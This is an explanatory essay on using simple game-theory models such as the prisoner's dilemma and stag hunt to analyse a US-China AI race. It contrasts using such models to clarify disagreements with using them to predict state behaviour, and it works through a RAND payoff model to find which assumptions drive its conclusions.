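# Simple games in AI governance: clarifying disagreements versus predicting what states will do

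## What a stylized game is and what it is asked to do

A stylized game is a deliberately simple model of a strategic situation, with few players, few actions and stated payoffs. In the most common one in AI governance, two countries, usually the United States and China, each choose whether to push ahead with more powerful AI or hold back. Analysts use the game to work out whether rivals could slow down together when each fears that the other will not.

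That fear stood in the way of a concrete proposal in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, soon voiced support. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events and describe one obstacle: a firm may be unwilling to slow down because it expects its competitors to keep going. Others make the same argument about countries.

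Small games suit this subject partly because it has few players and little data. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains. It models only two states, on the grounds that few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Scholars of wars or trade disputes can collect many past cases and count how they ended, but no race to superintelligence has yet run its course. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the direct empirical evidence on such races as limited.

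### Two countries and one table

Suppose that countries A and B each choose between two actions, race and restrain, without seeing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number that records how much a country likes an outcome, taking into account everything it cares about, such as wealth, military security and the danger of an accident. For now only the order of the numbers matters, with 4 for a country's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

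| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's payoff comes first in each cell. Game theorists use standard letters for the four payoffs. A player gets T ("temptation") when it races alone (here 4), R ("reward") when both show restraint (3), P ("punishment") when both race (2), and S ("sucker") when it alone shows restraint (1).

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other side. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, so racing is A's best response. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so racing is again the best response. Racing is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2.

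Mutual racing is also the table's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint would give each country 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by racing instead. So an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player with a dominant action needs to know only its own payoffs. It can decide without any view of the other side's character or intentions.

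### Four games from two comparisons

A country facing such a table makes just two comparisons. If the rival shows restraint, it compares T with R. If the rival races, it compares P with S. Reversing the result of either comparison produces a different game.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Each country races whatever the other does, and both do worse than if both had restrained. |
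| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S | 3, 4, 2, 1 | Each country wants to match the other, so restraint depends on trust. |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 1, 2 | Each country would like to race alone but would rather give way than race together. |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 3, 4, 1, 2 | Each country restrains whatever the other does, and nobody needs a treaty. |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The first table above is a prisoner's dilemma.

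The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. When the game is applied to two countries developing AI, it has two equilibria if neither country chooses at random: both show restraint or both race. Both countries prefer mutual restraint. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, since part of the "stag" is the mutual prevention of dangerous mistakes.

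In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a country's best choice depends on what it believes the other side will do. Suppose the example payoffs measure how much A values each outcome, not just how it ranks them, and let b be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraining then gives A an expected payoff of 4b + 1(1 − b), and racing gives 3b + 2(1 − b). The two are equal at b = 1/2, so A restrains if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. If being left behind is much worse, so that S is −3 instead of 1, the order of the payoffs stays the same and the game is still a stag hunt, but A now needs to be more than 83 percent sure that B will restrain. Two countries that both want mutual restraint can therefore fail to reach it simply because they aren't sure enough of each other.

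Chicken is modeled on two drivers heading straight at each other. In each of its two equilibria, one country races and the other gives way. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it will never yield, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome.

People easily confuse a fifth order, T > P > R > S, with the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is still dominant, but both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. Showing that racing is dominant does not prove there is a dilemma, since in deadlock neither government would want a treaty even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

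A description in words rarely settles which of these games applies. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, asked a language model to match entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-by-two games. The model classified 604 of 1,612 entries as real strategic interactions, and those fitted about three games each on average. They had told the model to be inclusive, which pushes the number up, but it is also hard to fill in a payoff table from a newspaper account of the AI race. Such accounts usually report that each side wants to win, but seldom whether each side would rather win alone than see both stop.

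### Playing once and playing again

Everything so far describes one-shot play, in which each country chooses only once. But AI development takes years, and governments revise budgets and rules along the way. Many analysts therefore study repeated play, in which the same countries face the same payoff table repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier choices.

How much this changes depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, each has reason to race in that round because the other cannot retaliate later. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so each has reason to race in round 99 as well, and so on back to the start. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game one hundred times. According to the Stanford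 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players did not follow the equilibrium of racing in every round, and people in later experiments have generally not raced constantly until the last few rounds.

If nobody knows which round is the last, the backward argument cannot start. Whether restraint can last then depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives next period's payoff, including the chance that the game continues. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above both countries restrain until one of them races, after which both race forever. A country that races first gets 4 instead of 3 today, a gain of 1. It then gets 2 instead of 3 in every later period, and those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. The losses total 9 at δ = 0.9, so racing leaves the country worse off, but only about 0.43 at δ = 0.3, so racing leaves it better off.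 The gain and the losses are equal at δ = 0.5.

With the same payoffs, restraint can be an equilibrium between patient governments but not between impatient ones. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead within a year or two has a low δ even if it is otherwise patient, because it doubts that there will be later rounds. Even a high δ does not guarantee restraint, because racing in every period remains an equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes.

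### Two uses of one claim

Commentators often reduce all this to the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody will slow down. People can use that claim for two quite different purposes, to clarify disagreements or to predict what states will do.

When used for clarification, a stylized game shows what conclusion follows from a set of payoffs, so that people can argue about the payoffs. This helps them find a crux, an assumption that leads people to different conclusions when they disagree about it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a model small enough to show how this works. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains as much as the other side loses, say +1 and −1. With some probability the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides suffer a catastrophe. If both race,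 each has an even chance of winning.

Suppose the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one analyst puts its probability at 5 percent. Racing alone is then worth T = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. The other payoffs are P = −0.45 and S = −1.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A second analyst agrees about everything except the probability, which she puts at 20 percent. For her, T is −1, P is −1.8 and S is −2.6. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome and an equilibrium, so the game is a stag hunt. The switch between the two games happens at a probability of 10 percent. The two analysts disagree only about how likely a developer is to lose control of its system, so arguing about Chinese intentions would not settle their disagreement.

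How bad defeat would be does not decide the type of game in the model, though people argue about it loudly. In the post that prompted the essay, Hunter Ash, who rejects AI safety arguments, stresses how terrible it would be if the other side won. Making defeat worse lowers P and S together but never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on how T compares with R, and neither involves defeat. It does make trust harder, as in the arithmetic above, because each side must be surer of the other before it will restrain itself. Ash also writes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

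Read as a prediction, the same sentence means that states will race. Ash also makes this claim, saying "there is no pause button". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as "compelled to race" although both understand that the technology is unsafe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the claim in mathematical form and concludes that the contest "structurally locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium". The payoff in that formula is a country's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a catastrophe that hurts both. Racing wins under this payoff because the formula leaves out any harm that racing could cause, so the crux is whether governments think this way.

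For a game to forecast what states will do, its payoffs must match how leaders actually see them, leaders must choose their best responses, and the game must include the right actions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China, starting from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and finds an equilibrium of mutual sabotage. That outcome cannot appear in a game where the only actions are "race" and "restrain".

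Laboratory evidence gives some reason for caution about predicting behavior from payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han had paired volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Volunteers playing for small sums are a weak guide to what governments will do, but even when the researchers set the payoffs themselves, changing one did not affect behavior as they expected.

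Some modelers say outright that their models are not meant for prediction. Roussel and colleagues write that their framework only indicates which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, not which strategy the other player will choose. *The Selfish Moratorium*, Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven's plain-language companion to that paper, aims to establish that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Whether the conditions for this hold today is, it says, "a separate question".

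A single sentence can use a game both to clarify a disagreement and to predict what states will do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model that yields a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on the payoffs. They write that if the United States and China both judge the benefits of being first to outweigh the risks, both "will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation". Anyone who accepts the model can use algebra to check that this choice follows from those judgments, but the algebra is not evidence of how governments will behave.

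## Whether a simplified model should explain, clarify or predict

The games described so far all falsely assume that a government is a single player with one settled set of payoffs and only two actions to choose between. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how much such false assumptions matter, and the answer depends on what the model is for. Analysts can judge a forecasting model by how often its forecasts come true, but they need a different standard for a model meant to explain an event or to clarify what two of them disagree about.

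### Judging a model by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of unrealistic assumptions in a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He held that we should judge a theory by its "predictive power", and that treating the realism of its assumptions as a further test was "fundamentally wrong and productive of much mischief". Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, reconstruct his reasoning with an example about falling objects. If we assume there is no air, we can explain well enough how fast a compact ball falls from a roof, but not how fast a feather does. We can't tell from the assumption alone when it is realistic enough, so we have to look at the results.

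Friedman did not keep to this position throughout the essay. He also asks whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which makes them worth examining. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that the essay is so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can construct several different positions from it.

Gibbard and Varian agree that no independent standard of realism exists, but they think Friedman's test fails when conditions change. Economists often want to know what will happen in circumstances nobody has seen yet. A model's past success is a reason to trust it there only if it succeeded because its assumptions were close to the truth. In their view, anyone who uses a model as an approximation is therefore claiming both that its assumptions are true to a certain degree and that, wherever they are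 true to that degree, its conclusions will be accurate enough for the purpose.

This objection is serious for models of an AI race. Friedman's test requires a record of predictions and outcomes, and no race to superintelligence has finished. An analyst has to extrapolate, so she depends on the assumptions that Friedman would let her ignore. In market models, as Gibbard and Varian point out, the mistakes of many firms or consumers often cancel out, provided that they don't all go in the same direction. A race between two governments offers little chance for this, and one leader's misjudgment can decide the outcome.

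### Learning from a deliberate distortion

Many models deliberately exaggerate or isolate one feature of a situation to see its effects, and aren't meant to be accurate. Gibbard and Varian call these models caricatures. The economist Michael Spence, for example, studied how people use college degrees to show employers that they are able. He began with a model in which education does nothing for a worker's productivity. He didn't believe this, but it let him separate the effect of showing ability from the effect of learning.

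Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) examines two famous caricatures to see what we can learn from them. The first is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Owners know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from worthless upward, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same reasoning applies at every other price, so no trade takes place, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

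Akerlof then changes one assumption. If owners know no more than buyers about individual cars, the two sides trade at some price. The comparison shows that the gap in knowledge closes the market in the model.

People buy used cars, so Akerlof's model is a poor description. He also doesn't derive a testable hypothesis from it, so Friedman's standard can't explain why nearly all economists regard the paper as important.

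Sugden's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only an eight-by-eight grid and two kinds of coin. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply segregated neighborhoods appear even though the rule doesn't require any coin to be in one. Sugden repeated this on a computer and got the same result.

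Schelling's grid model is at least a counterexample to the claim that sharp segregation must come from government policy or strong prejudice. It doesn't have to resemble any actual city to show that sharp segregation can arise without either. The stag hunt can likewise serve as a counterexample to an argument some people make about AI, that both countries must race because restraining alone is a country's worst outcome. In a stag hunt, restraining alone is the worst outcome, but mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, so the argument is invalid whatever Washington and Beijing actually want.

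Sugden thinks Akerlof and Schelling were after more than this. Each suggests that some pattern is common in the real world, that a certain cause is also common, and that the cause tends to produce the pattern. The model supports only the last of these claims, and only indirectly. For Sugden, a model is an imaginary world built by the modeler, and we can't deduce anything about the real world from it. We have to infer by induction, and we can be more confident in the inference the more credible the imaginary world is as an account of what could have been true.

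He also complains that Gibbard and Varian say too little about how a caricature explains anything. They praise simple models for being easy to grasp, but simplicity helps only if there is a true claim to get across. They do offer a test, which is to caricature the same situation in a quite different way and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, economists usually assume that firms maximize profits perfectly. In some other models, firms make mistakes and the worst ones go out of business, but the industry behaves much the same in the long run. That gives some reason to think the conclusion doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

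None of this shows that any particular caricature is good. The philosopher Russell Dancy, in a comment printed after Gibbard and Varian's paper, said that critics of mainstream economics object to its particular models, which they consider "not selective but fictional", rather than to models in general.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein readily calls his models fiction. *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a model as a story whose ending must follow from its beginning under a solution concept, which is a rule, such as equilibrium, for deciding what counts as an outcome. On this view, models can be interesting or uninteresting, realistic or unrealistic, and even beautiful or ugly, but not right or wrong, and a good model doesn't have to predict anything or be tested empirically.

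The political scientists Kevin Clarke and David Primo compare models to maps, which people judge by whether they serve a purpose. A subway map distorts distances, which makes it bad for planning a walk, but it is still the right map for changing trains. This is the most practical of these positions for someone reading a policy paper, because the modeler must state the model's purpose before anyone judges the result. On this view, success at one purpose is no evidence of success at another, so a game that helps two officials find where they disagree may be useless for predicting what either will do.

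### Game theorists on forecasting

Game theorists disagree about whether their subject is a forecasting tool. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) collects statements from both sides. In 2003, Colin Camerer listed "predicting what is likely to happen" as one of game theory's two important uses. Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath told readers of their 2004 textbook that they could use game theory to "foresee what actions they will take and what outcomes will result". Robert Wilson of Stanford disagreed: "Game theory does not offer any specific answers to any specific situation." He thought it offers a list of things to take into account.

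In 1975, Martin Shubik called the assumptions of formal game theory "peculiarly rationalistic" (quoted in Green 2002, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*). They are that players calculate accurately with almost no effort, know everything about their surroundings, perceive it all correctly, and have clear goals that stay the same throughout the game. Shubik thought these assumptions might suit chess or backgammon, and perhaps a rough model of a market, but he thought a family quarrel or the bargaining over an international treaty would be much harder to capture. Any agreement between the United States and China on AI would require that kind of bargaining.

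Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) note that economists may mean qualitative predictions, or predictions that come from analogies instead of general rules. Expecting countries to find restraint harder when cheating is harder to detect is different from forecasting that Beijing will reject a particular treaty next spring. Wilson's remark counts against only the second kind of claim, whereas the textbook passage appears to claim that models can provide both.

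### How a clarifying model can fail

A modeler who only wants to clarify still has claims to defend once she applies her model to real actors. Gibbard and Varian distinguish a model from an applied model. A table about players A and B isn't about anyone in particular, so its assumptions can't be false. Once an analyst says that A is the United States and B is China, she has an applied model, and each of its statements may be true, roughly true or badly wrong. Papers on the AI race usually take this step within a few pages.

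Sugden points out that Akerlof cautiously says his ideas "may" explain various institutions, yet also discusses insurance, the employment of minorities and credit markets in poor countries. Sugden argues that this material would be redundant if Akerlof were only exploring the logic of a model. Likewise, advice to governments at the end of a policy paper would be redundant if the paper were only exploring a model's logic.

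A model meant only to clarify can still be flawed, just as an argument can. In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat proposes treating models as arguments and as devices for arguing, and people often criticize arguments without treating them as forecasts.

The most common fault in a simple model is probably an unnoticed assumption that determines the result. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* may contain one in its small model, which gives a catastrophe the same probability whether one country races or both do. The analyst who put that probability at 20 percent got a stag hunt, with P = −1.8 and S = −2.6. Suppose she thinks that two countries racing each other would cut more corners, so that the probability rises to 30 percent when both race. P falls to −0.3 × 9 = −2.7, which is below S. Restraint is now her best choice whatever the rival does, and the game has become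 harmony. Mutual racing was an equilibrium at any probability of catastrophe in the original version because of an assumption that few readers would have questioned. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, but they list it among those that could change the game.

A result may also be too fragile to teach anything. Rubinstein gives an example, partly as a joke, by turning a Chekhov story into a game. An employer has 17 pretexts for docking his governess's pay, each by one ruble. Each time, she can agree or quit, and quitting would cost her 8.5 rubles and him 100. If nine pretexts remain, giving in to all of them would cost her more than quitting, so she would refuse, and he doesn't ask. If 17 remain, she can expect him to stop after eight, and since losing 8 rubles is better than quitting, she gives in eight times. But if there are 18, she would lose nine rubles before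 he stopped, so she would refuse at once, and he never asks. The extra pretext saves her 8 rubles, but nobody who argues about power and wages thinks the number of pretexts is what matters.

However, sensitivity can be useful when the result depends on something the parties dispute rather than on a detail the modeler happened to pick. The switch between games at a 10 percent probability of catastrophe is the most useful thing about the essay's model, because people disagree about that probability.

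Finally, a model can be sound and robust and still leave its users no clearer about their disagreement. Abraham and colleagues use a single number for the shared harm from a risky AI, which covers misuse by people building weapons, loss of control over the system, and instability between great powers. An official worried about terrorists and another worried about an AI escaping human control could agree on the number and everything that follows from it, then discover that they want different treaties. An easy test would be to have each official write down what they think the disagreement is about, before seeing the model and again afterwards. If the second answers are no more specific than the first, the model hasn't clarified the disagreement for them.

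### What recent AI papers promise and what they conclude

Four recent papers show how hard it is to keep to one purpose. Abraham and colleagues set out to represent the policy debate in a "mathematically neutral" model. The algebra treats the two countries alike and recommends nothing, but the assumptions are less neutral: exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence, racing improves a country's chance of being that one, and both governments see the risks in the same way. They acknowledge this, and when listing assumptions that might be wrong, they note that coming second could be an advantage.

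The paper words some of its findings more strongly than its model supports. The statement that both countries "will prioritize" racing at least depends on an "if" two sentences earlier. In the preface, however, Abraham and colleagues write that their model suggests incentives "will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries design ways to coordinate, which is a claim about incentives today. In one of the model's two cases, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Which case applies depends on the sizes of the first-mover advantage and the shared cost, and they give no numerical values for either. They also describe competitors as "more likely to accelerate" when the benefits of being first exceed the risks, but their basic model contains no such likelihood, since racing in it is either dominant or not.

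Root has the modest aim of formalizing "some of the strategic dynamics" on the way to artificial general intelligence, but then promises to determine the "most likely actions and payoffs". Calling an equilibrium the most likely outcome would require evidence that governments in comparable positions have usually ended up there. Replacing "most likely" with "equilibrium" would make the sentence a description of a game again.

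Roussel and colleagues keep the two purposes further apart. They first disclaim any forecast of the rival's choice, then work out how bad a loss of control must look before a pause serves a state's own interest. They argue only afterwards that a stable moratorium is "increasingly plausible", citing outside evidence that fear of AI is growing, such as open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park. This order is sensible because a reader can accept the game and still reject the evidence.

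Much of the evidence can be rejected. Polls of Americans don't measure what officials in Washington believe, let alone officials in Beijing. The evidence also includes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues also say that their conclusion holds only if the other variables don't change. In their model, a larger advantage for the winner makes a pause harder to sustain, so if governments have come to value winning more while fearing AI more, a moratorium may be no closer than before.

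*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the plainest warning against reading a simple model's results as predictions. It models a verified pause during which computing power keeps growing, so each country has less and less time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. In the main example, mutual compliance can be an equilibrium through month 18.9. Gan writes that "the date comes from chosen inputs" and notes under the tables that such dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. But the abstract also reports month 18.9, with only the caveat that it comes from an example. The decimal point suggests more precision than the inputs can support. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it means that no agreement can begin. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to survival and strategic control.

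The general result is more robust than the date. Gan varies how alike the two countries are, what each has at stake, and how large a lead must be to count as decisive. In every variant where the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less two years into the pause. In Gibbard and Varian's terms, the conclusion survives changes in the caricature, although all the variants share the same basic picture of growing computing power.

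The main example assumes that a lagging country gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes a rival that has paused. Gan acknowledges that if only reaching the final milestone first counted, a secret advance by the laggard would not be decisive, because the leader would restart and still finish ahead. Yet in the introduction Gan calls the result "a test that Plan A, and any agreement like it, must pass". Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China. An agreement could fail that test and still hold if neither government thought a temporary lead was worth cheating for.

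## How a small game shows which assumption drives a gloomy conclusion

The model that Abraham and colleagues published in 2025 through RAND, an American policy research organization, is small enough to examine in full. It yields either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on four quantities and an assumption about how one of them behaves.

### Prizes, odds and a shared cost

Two countries each choose once whether to race or restrain. Restraint here doesn't mean stopping. A country that restrains keeps developing AI at its normal pace, while one that races shifts resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. That country receives a prize A. The other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology. (A and B are now prizes,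 not countries.)

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one races, the country that holds back arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one country races, both face an expected harm c from a risky AI.

Abraham and colleagues leave these as letters. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3.

| Payoff | Formula | With these numbers | c = 1 | c = 2 |
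|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8.2 − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| R (both restrain) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 7 − c | 6 | 5 |
| S (restrain alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 5.8 − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |

When c is 1, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 2, R is greater than T, and the game is a stag hunt.

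### Where the game switches

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is what a country gains, before subtracting c, by racing against a rival that restrains. Racing raises its chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent, and arriving first is worth 6 more than arriving second, so the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller, so with these numbers it switches at c = 1.2.

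Subtracting S from P gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) again, but without c. If the rival is racing, both countries bear c anyway, so a country that joins in raises its own chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent and adds nothing to the danger. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium however terrible the catastrophe is, even if c were 100 and each country got −93 from mutual racing and 7 from mutual restraint.

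A country needs less trust in its rival to choose restraint when the loss from racing is larger. Racing gains the country 1.2 whatever the rival does, but it adds the loss c only if the rival shows restraint. If b is the probability that the rival does so, restraint is the better choice when bc is more than 1.2. So b must be above 60 percent when c is 2, but only above 10 percent when c is 12.

The stag hunt appears in the RAND model because the cost is shared. In the nuclear arms race in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building weapons costs the builder 1 and lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival, so (T, R, P, S) = (1, 0, −1, −2), a prisoner's dilemma. If building cost 3 instead, the payoffs would be (−1, 0, −3, −2), and each country would stay unarmed whatever the other did. Raising the cost never produces a stag hunt in this game, because a country always saves the cost of its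 own weapons by not building them. In the RAND model, a country facing a racing rival can't save anything by holding back.

### What a second racer adds

That last result depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but don't work out what happens without it. The following extension, which isn't part of their paper, does.

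Let the shared cost be c1 if one country races and c2 if both do. Then T = 8.2 − c1, S = 5.8 − c1 and P = 7 − c2. As before, racing is the best reply to restraint if c1 is below 1.2. But racing is the best reply to racing only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c2 − c1. Here, that means the second racer must add less than 1.2 to the shared cost.

| c1 | c2 | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.2, 7, 6, 4.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
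| 2 | 2 | 6.2, 7, 5, 3.8 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 3 | 7.2, 7, 4, 4.8 | Chicken |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2, 7, 3, 3.8 | Harmony |

The first and third rows have the same danger from a lone racer and differ only in how much danger a second racer adds. The second racer may add a lot if close competition makes both countries skip safety tests, or very little if one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster.

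The payoffs also assume that if only one country races, both suffer the full harm c even when the careful country builds AGI first. The paper doesn't list this as a limitation, although Abraham and colleagues distinguish a riskier AGI, which comes from racing, from a less risky one, which comes from restraint. Suppose instead that the harm occurs only if a racing country builds AGI first. A lone racer then causes the harm 70 percent of the time and two racers always cause it, so c1 = 0.7c and c2 = c. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 1.7, a stag hunt from there to 4, and harmony above 4. If the harm is large enough, restraint is now the better choice even against a racing rival, because it leaves a 30 percent chance that the careful version comes first. This revised assumption is plausible only if a racer that loses would then give up its own risky project.

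### A procedure for finding the crux

The same steps work for other small models:

1. Write down what each side gets from each outcome, using quantities that people actually argue about.
2. Compare T with R and P with S, and simplify until there is an inequality that decides each comparison.
3. Ask the people who disagree for their own values, and find the parameter that puts them on opposite sides of an inequality.
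4. Ask what evidence bears on that parameter.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, to work out which changes in payoffs make cooperation between states more likely, such as a smaller loss from being exploited. The economist Dani Rodrik has proposed a similar procedure for choosing among models, which Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018) describe and formalize in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*. Rodrik looks for "critical assumptions", which would substantially change the conclusion if made more realistic. In a model that predicts that a tax will raise the price of cigarettes, the exact number of tobacco firms isn't critical, because the price rises whatever that number is. Rodrik wants economists to check only the critical assumptions against evidence from the case at hand.

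Suppose two officials accept every number in the running example except c, which one puts at 1 and the other at 2. Because c measures only the harm that racing adds, arguing about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe won't settle their disagreement. If both regard a catastrophe as a loss of 100, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when racing adds 1.2 percentage points to its probability. Someone who expects a catastrophe with probability 30 percent under restraint and 31 percent under racing is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while someone much more hopeful, who puts the figures at 1 and 5 percent, is in a stag hunt. Surveys that ask experts for a single probability of doom don't measure how much they think racing adds to the risk. Evidence about what safety researchers could achieve with more time would be more useful.

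If the officials disagree about x instead, they need different evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement to restrain, with one parameter for the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins the resulting race. That chance might be close to 50 percent if the other side notices quickly, and much higher if the violator can first build a substantial lead. Quick detection would similarly push x toward one half in the RAND model. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the gain from racing, to 0.6, which turns the prisoner's dilemma at c = 1 into a stag hunt. So officials who disagree about who would win may actually disagree about how long a country could race in secret.

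The procedure can also show that a parameter matters less than its author thinks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* subtracts ψ times the rival's capability from a country's own, and bases its prisoner's dilemma on this "rivalry coefficient" being positive. Suppose a country's capability is 2 if it races and 1 if it restrains. Racing then adds 1 to its payoff whatever ψ is, so ψ doesn't affect the choice, only whether both countries would have been better off restraining. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 1 when both race and 0.5 when both restrain, so both prefer mutual racing and the game is a deadlock. On these payoffs it becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own.

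The paper justifies leaving out the harm from misaligned AI by saying that strategic defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a "prospective" one. This claim about how governments weigh delayed harm can be put into the RAND model. If each year of delay reduces a harm's weight by a tenth, a harm of 2 that arrives five years after the prize counts as about 1.18 today. That is just under the 1.2 threshold, so the delay alone turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two officials who agree about the science could still disagree about which game they face because they weigh delayed harm differently.

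Comparing R and P also matters, because it separates a dilemma from deadlock. In the RAND model R exceeds P by exactly c, so a positive cost guarantees that both countries prefer mutual restraint. The laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han lacks that guarantee. Its payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is deadlock because P exceeds R. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safe development do better than two who never choose it only if the maximum risk of a setback is above about 13 percent. Both risk levels in the experiment were far above that point, so the payoffs favored mutual safety in both conditions.

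### Second movers, unequal payoffs and private information

Abraham and colleagues list several other assumptions that could change their game, and most can be tested the same way. One is that arriving second might be an advantage. The game can change even if second place is still worse than first. With c = 1, raising B from 4 to 6 cuts the gain from racing to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If B is greater than A, the gain is negative and each country chooses restraint regardless of what the other does. The relevant evidence is about how quickly a follower could copy the leader's system and whether the leader could prevent it.

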